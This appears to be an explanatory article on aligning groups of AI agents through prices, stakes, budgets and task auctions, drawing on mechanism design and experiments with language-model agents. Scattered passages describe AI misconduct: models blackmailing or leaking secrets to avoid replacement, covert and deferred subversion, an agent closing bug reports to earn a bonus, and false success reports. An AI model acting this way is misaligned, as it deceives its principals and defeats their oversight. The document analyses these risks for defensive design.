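# Prices, stakes and budgets as tools for aligning groups of AI agents

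## Agents, principals and incentive mechanisms

Incentive mechanisms for AI agents are rules that tie what an agent earns, can lose or may spend to what it reports and does. An agent here is an AI system that acts to complete a task, usually a language model with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Many companies now run these agents in groups, and the agents in one group may belong to different firms with different interests. The idea of using money to influence agents comes from mechanism design, a branch of economics that developed in the 1960s and 1970s, and from computer scientists who were letting programs bid for work by 1980.

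For example, an operator that maintains an online shop's payment software might use some agents to write code changes, others to test them, and others to review them before release. Different firms supply the agents, and each firm pays for the computing its agent uses and keeps the fees its agent earns. The operator receives the finished code, test results and review comments, but an agent may take thousands of steps to produce its output, and nobody at the shop has time to read every step.

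The operator is the *principal*, the person or organisation whose goals the agents should serve. Each supplying firm is an *owner*, which runs an agent and bears the agent's gains and losses. Someone who runs an agent for their own purposes is both owner and principal. In the shop's case the two are different parties, and their interests diverge even if the software isn't malicious, because a firm that collects a flat fee per review earns more when its agent reads less. *Alignment* here means that the agents do what the operator wants, including in the steps the operator never checks.

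The gap can also come from the model itself. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue that language models sometimes pursue goals nobody gave them. They cite simulated tests in which models from several developers blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. They also apply the economic concept of *agency loss*, the difference between what the principal intended and what it gets, to AI systems. Payment works most directly on an owner's wish for profit, and it is much less certain whether it works on a model's own dispositions.

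### What the principal cannot see

*The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) describes an agent who chooses an action that affects both itself and a principal. The principal decides in advance how the agent's fee will depend on what the principal can observe afterwards. The problem is hard because the result also depends on chance, so the principal can't reliably infer the action from it. For example, a code reviewer can miss a bug despite being careful, or be careless and miss nothing because the code has no bugs.

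*Hidden knowledge* is relevant information that the agent has observed and the principal has not. Suppose the shop needs a change to its currency conversion. The owner of one coding agent has tried the agent on dozens of similar jobs and knows that it usually fails. The operator sees only the agent's good average record. The owner has no reason to disclose the failures when there is a fee for taking the job.

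*Hidden action* concerns what the agent does once it has the job. A review agent can trace every path through the changed code, or it can skim the change and write a few plausible comments. Both approaches produce a report of about the same length, and the operator cannot tell them apart by looking. Economists often call hidden information "adverse selection" and hidden action "moral hazard", terms they took from insurance. Arrow preferred the plainer names because the insurance terms properly fit only special cases.

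AI agents may have information that buyers lack, even though a few companies make the leading models and anyone can test them. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026), a study of agents as bidders for programming tasks, argues that a model's average record does not show how well it will do on a particular task or how much computing it will use. An agent also includes surrounding software, an execution environment and information from whoever runs it, and a buyer may see none of these. On 50 programming tasks, the best single model solved 37, while someone who always picked the right model out of six would have solved 42. Better selection could therefore have added at most five solved tasks, and an agent can contribute to that gain only if it has some idea of its own chances that the buyer lacks.

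Watching the agents more closely soon becomes impractical, as Rauba and colleagues explain. A human supervisor gains nothing from delegation once checking the work takes longer than doing it. A supervising language model reads faster, but it can take in only a limited amount of text at once and tends to lose track of details in long texts. The reasoning that a model writes down also does not always reflect how it reached its answer. The shop can still check some reviews at random and use a payment rule that depends on the results.

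Rauba and colleagues extend principal-agent vocabulary to deception by the models themselves. They treat what safety researchers call "covert subversion", in which a model secretly works against its principal now, as hidden action. "Deferred subversion", in which a model behaves well until it has won trust, is hidden knowledge about what kind of agent the principal has taken on. This mapping is useful, but they concede that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to enter a contract.

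### Rules that make honesty pay

A *mechanism* is a rule that turns what agents report or do into assignments and payments. The concept goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel Prize in economics. In his version, described in the Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), participants send messages, and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. The designer cannot dictate the messages but can choose a rule under which each agent does best by reporting honestly or by taking the action the principal wants. Economists call such a mechanism *incentive compatible*.

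For example, suppose an operator auctions a coding job to three agents, whose owners would spend $4, $6 and $9 on computing to do it. The operator does not know these costs and wants the cheapest agent to do the work. If the lowest bidder wins and is paid what it bid, the $4 agent would earn nothing by bidding $4. It should bid as much as it can without losing, perhaps $5.90, so it must guess what the others will bid. If it guesses wrong and bids too much, say $6.50, the job goes to an agent with higher costs.

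Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) proposed a different payment rule, now known as the second-price auction. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the lowest bidder gets the job for a fee equal to the second-lowest bid. (In a sale, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.) Suppose all three agents bid their costs. The $4 agent wins, receives $6 and gains $2. It would also have received $6 if it had bid $2 or $5.90, because the winner's fee depends only on the other bids. If it had bid $7, it would have lost the job. The $6 agent cannot gain by changing its bid either. It could win by bidding $3, but it would then receive $4 and lose $2. Whatever the others bid, no bidder gains by misstating its cost, so none needs to study its competitors. Vickrey considered this saving in effort one of the method's chief advantages.

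The result depends on Vickrey's assumption that the bidders do not collude. If the owners of the $4 and $6 agents agree that the second will bid $8.90, the fee rises from $6 to $8.90 and they can share the difference. Each agent must also know its own cost, or an honest bid may be badly wrong. The auction deals only with hidden knowledge about cost. The $4 agent may be cheap because it skips the tests, and the bidding does not reveal or discourage that.

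When a principal cannot observe an agent's effort, a problem known as hidden action, the fee should depend on results. Suppose a careful code review costs the agent's owner $3 in computing and a careless one costs almost nothing. Ninety per cent of releases are free of serious bugs after a careful review, compared with 60 per cent after a careless one. Under a flat fee, the careless review is more profitable. A bonus for each clean release makes the careful review more profitable if it exceeds $10, because careful review raises the chance of earning the bonus by 30 percentage points, and 30 per cent of $10 is the $3 computing cost. Rauba and colleagues give a similar example of a gold miner whose effort the employer cannot see. Replacing the miner's fixed wage with a $100 payment for a rich find raises the employer's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

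Penalties could create the same incentive as bonuses, but they are limited by the *participation constraint*, the requirement that an honest agent expects to gain by taking part. Suppose the shop pays $4 for a clean release and takes $10 from the owner when a serious bug gets through. The owner then loses an average of 40 cents per job with careful work and $1.60 with careless work. The owner has a reason to be careful, but no sensible owner would accept the job, because even careful work loses money.

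Sometimes no rule can meet every requirement at once. The Nobel Prize article gives the example of a piano sale in which the seller and buyer each know only their own valuation. If they split the difference between their stated prices, the seller gains by overstating and the buyer by understating. With valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best they can achieve is to trade only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25, so they miss some sales that would have benefited both. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism with voluntary participation can avoid such losses without an outside subsidy. A shop that depends on one specialised agent is much like the piano buyer. The auction above avoided this problem because three agents competed for a job that the shop was sure to buy.

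Work on AI agents uses four main kinds of incentive. A price determines which agent gets the work, as in the auction. A payment for forecasts influences what agents report, such as a tester's estimate of the chance that a release will fail. A stake is a deposit that an agent or its owner loses if someone shows that a specified violation occurred. A budget limits the resources an agent can use. It is usually set in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes, which are also the usual measure of how much computing it uses.

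Arrow cautioned that such rules govern real relationships only in part. The relationship between physician and patient fits the theory almost perfectly, he observed, yet the physician's fee does not depend on whether the patient recovers. Contracts with many conditions are costly to write, understand and verify. Superiors judge executives on criteria that nobody could have stated beforehand, and ethics and reputation supply much of the incentive that in theory comes from money. AI agents change some of this because software can apply a long payment rule at almost no cost, but somebody still has to decide whether a review was any good.

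### From dispersed knowledge to bidding programs

The argument for using prices to coordinate people is older than the theory of mechanisms. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that central planners would lack the information they need, however well they could calculate. Much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances, such as a half-filled ship or an idle machine, and only the person on the spot has it. In his best-known example, tin becomes more expensive when a source of supply disappears or a new use arises. Its users need to know only the price to economise, and hardly any of them know why it rose.

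Computer scientists adopted bidding from markets before they adopted prices. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described how networked computers could divide a problem among themselves. A computer with a task to assign broadcasts an announcement that states who may bid, what a bid should contain and when bidding closes. Idle computers rank the announcements they have received and bid on the one that suits them best. The announcer manages the task and awards the contract, and the contractor may split the task and announce the parts in turn. In Smith's example, processors that map vehicle traffic look for sensors, and each bid gives a sensor station's position and lists its equipment. The computers do not pay one another. They are designed to cooperate, so bids are assumed to be true, and Smith does not address whether a bidder might exaggerate.

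*A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* (Wellman, 1993) uses prices to allocate resources among programs. In its system, WALRAS, the programs act as consumers and producers in an artificial economy. For each good, an agent submits a curve showing how much it would buy or sell at every price. An auction finds and posts the price at which supply meets demand, the agents revise their bids for other goods in response, and the process repeats until nothing changes. The process is guaranteed to settle under certain conditions, mainly that a rise in one good's price never reduces demand for the others. The resulting allocation is efficient in the sense that no agent could do better without another doing worse.

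Wellman called the design of such systems "incentive engineering" and placed it within mechanism design. But he programmed his agents to treat prices as given, whereas a self-interested agent with few competitors would notice that its own bids move the price. Later in the 1990s, the Hayek machine used a market within a single learning program, whose parts paid one another for the right to act.

Language models have revived the idea with agents whose behaviour nobody writes line by line. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point to products such as OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, which uses a web browser much as a person does. Developers increasingly aim to build agents that can carry out long plans and make transactions along the way. Fradkin and Krishnan, among others, have since built auctions for coding tasks, and other researchers have proposed whole economies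 of agents. Smith and Wellman could write their programs to be honest or competitive, but a designer who admits other firms' language-model agents does not have that control. Hadfield and Koh compare the goals that developers give to AI systems with incomplete contracts because neither can cover every case, so even an agent that optimises well may be optimising something its developer did not intend.

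Prices may also carry less information in a market of such agents. Hadfield and Koh consider AI agents that shop on people's behalf and sometimes misjudge what those people want. Prices still reflect human wants if each buyer is small and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. In Hayek's tin example, each user knew something about their own circumstances that the others did not. Agents that run on the same underlying model are likely to share their mistakes, so the prices they set together could reflect one misjudgement repeated many times.

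## Why a payment would change what an AI agent does

Suppose the shop offers a $12 bonus for each release that proves free of serious bugs. That is more than the $10 needed to make careful review pay better than careless review, so the bonus should buy careful reviews, but only if four premises hold:

1. The agent or its owner values the currency.
2. Whoever decides how to do the work understands the payment rule.
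3. The rule ranks the available actions in the same order as the principal does.
4. Someone enforces the rule.

If neither the agent nor its owner values dollars, the bonus changes nothing. If the decision-maker misreads the rule, the response is unpredictable, and the agent may work hard at the wrong thing. A rule that pays more for worse actions is more dangerous, because an agent that wants the money and understands the rule will do the wrong thing more reliably. For example, if "free of bugs" means that nobody files a bug report for a week, an agent with access to the bug tracker can earn the bonus by closing reports.

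A sensible rule still fails without enforcement. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) models a personal assistant that reports on its own success. When nobody checks the report, the assistant earns the most by reporting success every time, however small the bonus, so the principal pays the bonus and gets no extra work.

### Four channels

A payoff can change an agent's behaviour in four ways. The agent may read the payoff rule in its prompt, the text that sets out its task. The developer may have trained the model on the payoff, adjusting it to make well-paid behaviour more likely. Selection may keep profitable agents and remove unprofitable ones. A human owner who bears a loss may change or withdraw the agent.

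| Channel | What changes | When it changes | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The agent's choices within a job | Immediately | The prompt omits the rule, or the model does not act on it |
| Training | The model's general tendencies | After retraining | The developer trained on a different payoff |
| Selection | The mix of agents in the market | After unprofitable agents leave | Someone subsidises them, or all the agents behave alike |
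| Owner | The agent's instructions, model or access | After the owner notices a loss | The owner cannot find the cause, or finds the loss too small to matter |

A penalty can change what an agent does through the agent's prompt or through its owner, and either can work without the other. Suppose a review agent copies customer records into a public log, and the shop takes $50 from the agent's owner. If the prompt never mentions the penalty, the agent will handle the next job in the same way. But the owner, having lost $50, looks for the cause and blocks the agent's access to the log. Now suppose the prompt threatens a $50 penalty that nobody ever collects. The threat might influence the agent, but it gives the owner no reason to do anything.

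The premises therefore have to hold for whoever makes the decision. If the owner responds to the penalty, the model need not value money or know that the penalty exists. Selection does not even require understanding, because when agents pay for their own tokens, those that spend more than they earn disappear, whatever their reason for spending. The owner's response and selection both work only after losses have occurred, so they suit frequent small failures better than a single disaster. Training can act before the first loss, but the trained behaviour may persist after the payoff changes. Collusion, for example, can continue after it stops being rewarded.

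### Promises of money in a prompt

The simplest way to test the prompt channel is to promise a model money. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting the zeros in a table. Each model attempted each task 20 times under each of several prompts. Average accuracy was 68.1 per cent when models were told there was no payment and 68.6 per cent when they were promised $0.50 per correct answer, a difference well within chance variation.

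Many language models can write more or less reasoning before they answer. Belotti and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that models have no effort to adjust, on the grounds that each query triggers a fixed computation. Their experiment had already set reasoning to "high" where it was adjustable and had capped the output, which left little room for a promise to increase the amount of reasoning.

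In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) used tasks with more room for improvement and rewards that the models appeared to value. Seven models first chose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as different policies or numbers of lives saved in different countries. A ranking fitted to some of each model's choices predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the rest. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's ranking.

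A panel of other language models compared the results without seeing the promised outcomes. It preferred the work done for the highly ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done under a direct instruction to try hard won 76.8 per cent of its comparisons, so the models could do better work and the panel could detect it. The promised outcome did matter in one case, when success would fund something harmful. That work won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work that had no sponsor.

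A model can thus choose consistently between outcomes without working harder to get the ones it prefers. Asking a model what it wants is not enough to establish the premise that it values the currency.

Su compared incentive wording with a change in resources in 240 runs, using two models and 60 tasks. The wording had no detectable effect. A policy that allotted more resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60 to 100 per cent, at 4.8 times the cost. Su calculates that the extra spending would pay for itself only where the original success rate was below 21 per cent. Su regards such resources as incentives if they depend on verified past results and the agent takes them into account when it acts. But extra computation can improve an answer even if the agent has no interest in earning more of it, so this result is better evidence that resources help than that agents respond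 to incentives.

### Matching markets

Payoffs in a prompt have much more influence when they determine which choice is best. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested this in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, using matching markets, which pair participants without prices, as when a city assigns pupils to schools. Five agents played job seekers, pupils or parents, and each of five possible partners had a priority order for the agents. Each agent received a "true preference list" and was told to match as high on it as possible. It then submitted a ranking, which could be false, and a fixed rule used the rankings to pair agents with partners. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 100 trials in each setting. They could see everyone's preferences, which made it as easy as possible to find a false ranking that would get them a better match.

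Under one of the rules, the Boston mechanism, an agent can sometimes gain by lying. Suppose agents A and B both want job X most and job Y next, while agent C wants Y most. The client for X prefers B, and the client for Y prefers A to C. If all three rank the jobs honestly, B gets X and C gets Y in the first round. Those assignments are final, so A gets neither job. A could have gotten Y by falsely ranking it first.

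Deferred acceptance removes the reason to lie by making early assignments provisional. After failing to get X, A applies for Y, and the client drops C in favour of A. This rule is *strategy-proof* for the agents that submit rankings, meaning none of them can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report.

The agents largely responded as the theory predicts. Truth-telling was lowest under the Boston mechanism, where agents that misreported often got a better partner than they would have if everyone had been honest. Under deferred acceptance, 95 per cent of the agents' reports were truthful in the two settings that matched an earlier experiment with people, compared with about 55 per cent of the people's. Under a variant called efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, which allows some profitable lies, the agents were truthful 87 per cent of the time and people about 70 per cent, though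 the agents' lies often backfired. The comparison between these two rules is weakened because the paper's appendix prints the same instructions for both, including a stage that belongs only to the variant.

The rules also made stable matches more common. A match is stable if no two participants would both prefer each other to their current partners. Deferred acceptance produced stable matches in at least 86 per cent of trials in every setting. When agents negotiated freely with randomly assigned partners, the best setting reached 60 per cent.

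Agents did not always report truthfully, however, even when the rule was strategy-proof. When agents chose in a random order, 99 to 100 per cent of reports were truthful. Top trading cycles, a more complicated rule in which participants in effect exchange their priorities, is also strategy-proof, but truth-telling with Gemini was mostly between 70 and 90 per cent. Across all the rules, agents were about four percentage points less truthful when the task was described as a "job market" than in the school and nursery versions, although the payoffs were the same.

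*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) found a sharper difference between models in a second-price auction, where an honest bid is always best. Llama 4 Scout bid its exact valuation of 90 in all 30 trials. Llama 3.1 8B did so once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. Both models always won, so the outcomes would not have revealed the difference. But a rival bidding 80 would have beaten a bid of 75. An operator that changed an agent's model could therefore change how well the auction works without noticing.

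These experiments support the premises about understanding the rule and ranking the actions. They provide little evidence about whether the agents valued anything, because Hoshino and colleagues told them what to want. Some agents named the matching rule and its best strategy in their written reasoning, although neither appeared in the prompts. The models had presumably learned about these famous rules from their training text, so they may do worse with a payment rule that an operator has just invented.

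### Abrupt responses

An operator also needs to know how much behaviour will change when a payment goes up or down. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested this in a pre-registered experiment, making the predictions and analysis rules public before the runs began. Twenty agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose among 16 positions on a line. The position at one end was the target and paid a control bonus. A competing reward rose to a peak at position 12, and agents earned a little extra for staying near others. Their prompts listed the payouts. Qian ran each combination of three bonus sizes and three reward sizes eight times, for 72 runs in total.

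The theory predicted that the population would move gradually towards the target as the bonus grew. This prediction applied only if the agents stayed spread out, but they bunched together in all 72 runs, so the formal verdict was that the experiment could not test it.

Whenever the bonus exceeded the peak reward, all 20 agents were on the target in every measured round of all 24 runs. When the peak reward was much larger than the bonus, they gathered at or near the peak. When it was only somewhat larger, chance could decide the outcome. With a bonus of 6 and a peak reward of 8.4, seven runs ended near the reward and one near the target.

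Qian then changed each payment from that starting point, in what the paper calls an exploratory comparison. Raising the bonus from 6 to 6.5 had no effect, while reducing the reward setting by 0.5 sent all the agents to the target in all eight runs. Qian concludes that interventions either switch a population's behaviour or do nothing. But the two changes were very different in size. The reward setting is multiplied by 12 at the peak, so the peak reward fell from 8.4 to 2.4, while the bonus rose by only 0.5. With the original reward, a bonus of 18 had also brought every agent to the target.

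Abrupt switching is to be expected from 20 copies of a model that all compare the same two numbers. Agents with different owners and costs would probably switch at different points, so their combined response could look smoother. If a shop's agents all run on one model, a small increase in a fine may have no effect unless it changes which action pays best. The model must also be able to interpret the payoffs. In Qian's earlier runs of the same game, a much smaller model chose almost at random whatever the payments were.

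### The dispute over rationality

Rauba and colleagues argue that researchers should treat multi-agent systems as principal-agent problems whenever the agents have information that is hard to observe and goals that conflict with the principal's. They consider the objection that language models may not maximise *utility*, a numerical measure of how much an agent values each outcome. Economic models usually assume that agents do this, but behavioural economists have shown that people often don't.

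They reply that assuming rationality is a deliberate simplification that makes complicated behaviour easier to analyse. They add that the assumption may fit these agents better than it fits people, because developers explicitly train and deploy the agents to optimise objectives. But the objective used in training may differ from the payment offered later. A model trained to give accurate answers may pursue accuracy consistently and ignore a $0.50 bonus, as the models in *Artificial Effort* apparently did.

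Evidence that language models choose consistently is mixed. Chen and colleagues (2023), as summarised in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets between two goods. They scored the choices on an index where 1 means that some fixed set of preferences could explain them all. The average was above 0.997 in every domain, higher than for people in comparable experiments. Later work found that a model's choices became substantially less consistent when it was told to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such results vary too much with the prompt, model and version to show a stable utility function.

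Another test is to change the size of the stakes. A utility maximiser should behave the same if every payoff in a game is multiplied by the same positive number. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that this scaling changed how much models cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The same change in scale often made some models cooperate more and others less. When no payoff exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. By contrast, *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) found that GPT-4o's average choices in a sequential version moved by at most four percentage points when a point was worth $5,000 instead of $50. That fits the theory, but a model that ignored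 the stakes would give the same result.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) takes a middle position, treating an agent as rational only up to a limited number of steps ahead and with some error. The agent's preferences may depend on the prompt, but the paper estimates that changing the prompt rarely reverses how an agent ranks nearby options in a well-designed mechanism. On this view, rationality is a property to measure for a particular model, prompt and rule. An operator that relies on the agent's owner to respond to incentives depends less on the agent's rationality, since an owner that loses money can replace an agent that ignores them.

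### An agent that wants something other than money

Money can sometimes constrain an agent that does not value it for its own sake. Suppose a flaw in training makes a review agent want computing time for its own project, and a dollar buys an hour. The agent could gain 10 hours by misusing a job, with a 50 per cent chance of losing a $30 deposit. The expected loss is $15, or 15 hours of computing, so the agent does better by behaving. With a $15 deposit, the expected loss would be only 7.5 hours, and the agent would gain more than it lost, on average, by misusing the job.

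Suppose a violation advances an agent's aim by *G* but carries a probability *p* of a penalty of *L* dollars. Each dollar can buy an amount *v* of progress towards the aim. If the agent keeps its gain even when caught, the penalty gives it a reason to comply only when *p* × *v* × *L* is greater than *G*.

This condition fails if the agent can steal computing power or get it from another account, because money then buys little that the agent could not get anyway, so *v* is close to zero. It also fails if the agent values a single act, such as hiding a back door in the payment software, more than anything money could buy. A larger deposit may not help, because the agent's owner can lose only what it has put at risk, and honest owners may refuse to risk so much.

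Paying such an agent can even make matters worse. If it needs money for its aim, it has a reason to work honestly and save its earnings until it would gain more than it would lose from a violation. Rauba and colleagues describe this as deferred subversion. Until the violation, the agent's record would look the same as that of an agent with no such aim.

A budget works differently, by limiting what the agent can do. An agent with no other source of computing cannot exceed its allowance, whatever its goals, although it can still do harm within the limit. The owner can also withdraw the agent, but the threat of withdrawal may itself prompt harmful behaviour. In the simulated tests that Rauba and colleagues cite, models reliably avoided such behaviour only when they faced neither a conflict of goals nor a threat to their continued operation. An owner who relies on replacing a misbehaving agent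 must therefore be able to do so without its cooperation.

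## Auctions that assign tasks to agents

A task auction uses bids to decide which agent does a job. An operator could more simply send every job to its strongest agent or its cheapest, or run both and keep whichever result passes the tests. An auction improves on these options only if the bids contain information that the operator lacks about the particular job.

### A cheap agent and a strong one

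In the theoretical part of *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan compare these options using two agents. A finished job is worth *V* to the principal. The weak agent spends *c* on an attempt and can do a share *p* of jobs of a given difficulty. The strong agent spends more, *C*, and can do a larger share, *P*. Before bidding, each agent finds out whether it can do the job at hand, and it stays out if it can't. The cheapest capable agent wins. If the two agents' abilities are independent, the average surplus, meaning the value of finished work minus the cost of computing, is

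*W* = *p*(*V* − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*P*(*V* − *C*)

The weak agent takes every job it can do, which contributes *p*(*V* − *c*) to the total. The strong agent takes the jobs that only it can do, which contribute the rest. Neither agent spends anything on a job that neither can do.

Suppose a finished job is worth $10. The weak agent costs $1 and can do half the jobs, while the strong agent costs $3 and can do 80 per cent. Always using the weak agent yields an average surplus of $4, while always using the strong one or always running both yields $5. The auction yields $7.30. Fradkin and Krishnan prove that the auction never does worse than any of these three rules. It does strictly better than a rule that would sometimes pick the wrong agent or pay for a redundant or hopeless attempt.

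A fourth rule, which they do not compare, comes closer. If the shop can test the results, it can try the weak agent first and call the strong one only after a failure. This finishes the same jobs as the auction and yields $6.50, losing only the cost of failed attempts. Bidding therefore helps most when failures are expensive or hard to detect.

The model's main assumption is that agents know whether they can do a job. Fradkin and Krishnan acknowledge that an auction doesn't need an assumption this strong, because even a rough signal of ability helps if it gives the operator new information.

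### The break-even bid

An agent that is unsure of success has to bid on its chances. Suppose it receives a price *b* if it succeeds, pays a penalty *F* if it fails, and spends *c* on tokens either way. With a probability *p* of success, its expected profit is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*F* − *c*. Setting this to zero gives the lowest price at which the agent does not expect to lose money:

*b* = (*c* + *F*(1 − *p*)) / *p*

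Suppose a task costs an agent $0.10 in tokens, failure carries a $2 penalty, and the agent has an 80 per cent chance of success. Its break-even bid is ($0.10 + 0.20 × $2) / 0.80, or $0.625. If the agent overestimates its chance at 93 per cent, it bids only about $0.26. If it then wins at a price of $0.40, it expects to gain 13 cents, but its true expected result is 0.80 × $0.40 − 0.20 × $2 − $0.10, a loss of 18 cents.

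Underconfidence is costly too. If the same agent estimates its chance of success at 63 per cent, it bids $1.33 and misses a job paying $1 that would have earned it $0.30 on average. Errors about token use matter less in this example. An agent that wrongly doubled its cost estimate to $0.20 would raise its bid only from $0.625 to $0.75.

Competition makes overconfidence worse. Among agents with equal ability and costs, the one with the most inflated estimate bids lowest and wins, so the winners' estimates will be less accurate than those of all bidders.

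### What a truthful auction guarantees

The second-price auction belongs to a family called Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanisms, after papers by Vickrey (1961), Clarke (1971) and Groves (1973). A VCG mechanism chooses the assignment with the highest total reported value, then pays each agent the difference that its presence makes to everyone else. In the earlier auction, the $4 agent received $6 because the operator would otherwise have had to use the $6 agent. Albayaydh and Zhao write that, for a broad class of problems, VCG mechanisms make honest reporting every participant's best strategy and produce an efficient assignment.

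The guarantee requires that each participant's value depend only on the assignment and on what that participant knows. *Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008) explains that jobs that can fail break this condition, because the principal's value for an assignment depends on the winner's true reliability, which only the winner knows. If the VCG formula used reported reliability, every agent would claim to be certain of success.

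Their solution is to make the payment depend on the result. The job goes to the agent with the highest expected surplus, *pV* − *c*. The winner receives *V* if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and in both cases it pays an amount equal to the runner-up's expected surplus. In their example, with dollars added, a finished job is worth $210:

| Agent | Cost | Chance of success | Expected surplus |
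|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30 | 50% | $75 |
| B | $100 | 100% | $110 |
| C | $60 | 90% | $129 |

C wins and owes B's surplus of $110, so it nets $100 from the operator if it succeeds and pays $110 if it fails. After its own cost of $60, it expects a profit of $19. Because success is worth the full $210 to C, it has a reason to spend $5 on extra checks if they raise its chance of success by at least 2.4 percentage points.

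Suppose A falsely claims to be certain of success. Its apparent surplus rises to $180, so it wins and owes $129. Before its $30 cost, A has an even chance of gaining $81 or losing $129. After that cost, it expects to lose $54 by lying.

An incentive-compatible auction gives an agent a reason to report what it believes, but it cannot make the belief accurate. If A sincerely believed that it was certain to succeed, it would make the same report honestly and win the job, and the expected surplus would be $75 instead of $129.

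In this case A's owner bears the loss. The operator ends up with $129 whether A succeeds or fails, provided it can collect that amount from A's owner after a failure. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit on the surplus lost in a similar auction. The limit grows in proportion to the value of the job and to the size of two errors, the sellers' in predicting acceptance and the buyer's in judging results.

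Honest reporting in these auctions depends on several other conditions besides the absence of collusion:

- **Attitude to risk.** According to Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings, in *Fault Tolerant Mechanism Design for General Task Allocation*, payment by result works only if agents are risk-neutral, so that an even chance of $20 is worth $10 to them. Chen and colleagues consider this reasonable for a provider that handles many small jobs.
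- **Later auctions.** *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) relies on a proof that assumes agents care only about the current transaction. An agent that will face the same rivals tomorrow may gain by misleading them today.
- **Stable preferences.** If an agent's preferences change with its prompt, *The Deterministic Horizon* argues, then under any VCG payment rule there is some set of prompts that makes lying worthwhile. This does not show that such prompts are common.

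Even when agents bid honestly, the operator may lose money if jobs are valuable only in combination. Suppose a code change and a database update are worth $3 together and nothing separately, and only one agent can do each. If either agent is missing, the whole $3 is lost, so each can command nearly $3 and the operator pays almost $6. Porter and colleagues prove that no mechanism for such cases can always combine honest reporting, voluntary participation, efficient assignment and no expected loss for the operator.

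An efficient assignment may also cost the buyer more than another assignment would. The payment rule in *Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (2026) minimises the buyer's expected bill while giving providers an incentive to report honestly and covering their costs. To use it, the buyer must already know how likely each provider is to have high or low costs.

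### How well six models knew their own chances

Some proposed marketplaces rely on agents' estimates of their own performance. *Agent Exchange* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that teams of agents quote a success rate along with a price. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan tested whether such estimates are accurate. They gave six models 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects with tests that show whether a fix works. Before each attempt, the model estimated its chance of success and the number of tokens it would use.

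The researchers then calculated a break-even bid from each pair of estimates, with a $2 penalty for failure. Each model bid alone against a price drawn at random between $0 and $1, and won the job at that price if its bid was lower. The last column of the table shows what each model would have earned by taking only jobs it could do.

| Model | Stated success | Actual success | Forecast tokens | Tokens used | Profit per task | Profit with perfect knowledge |
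|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | $0.303 | $0.391 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | $0.050 | $0.375 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | $0.006 | $0.385 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | $0.007 | $0.227 |

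The models' actual success rates were within about five percentage points of one another, but the rates they predicted differed by more than 30. Only the two Claude models forecast better than they would have by giving their own average success rate for every task. All six models underestimated their token use, Gemini by a factor of 31.

Underconfidence cost the GPT models most of their possible profit. GPT-5.2 won only 5.4 per cent of its auctions. Gemini, which was overconfident, won 84.6 per cent and earned the most. But no model bid against a rival in this simulation, so the results could not show the harm Gemini might do by taking jobs from better agents.

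Fradkin and Krishnan next showed each model a summary of its record on the other tasks, including its success rate and usual error. The models' average stated chance of success rose from 72.7 to 80.6 per cent, close to the actual success rate of 79.0 per cent, but average profit fell from $0.085 to $0.082 per task. The summary corrected the models' overall confidence but did little to help them tell which tasks they would fail.

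They also ran a live market on 50 of the tasks. Each model stated an asking price and its chance of success, and the operator's software chose the bid with the best expected value. If the winner failed, a different model could try. The operator paid for the computing, so no outside owner had money at risk. The payment rule was not a VCG mechanism.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
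| Market, first run | 29 |
| Market, repeated | 23 |
| Market, with bidders shown their records | 28 |
| Central router | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, two attempts | 24 |

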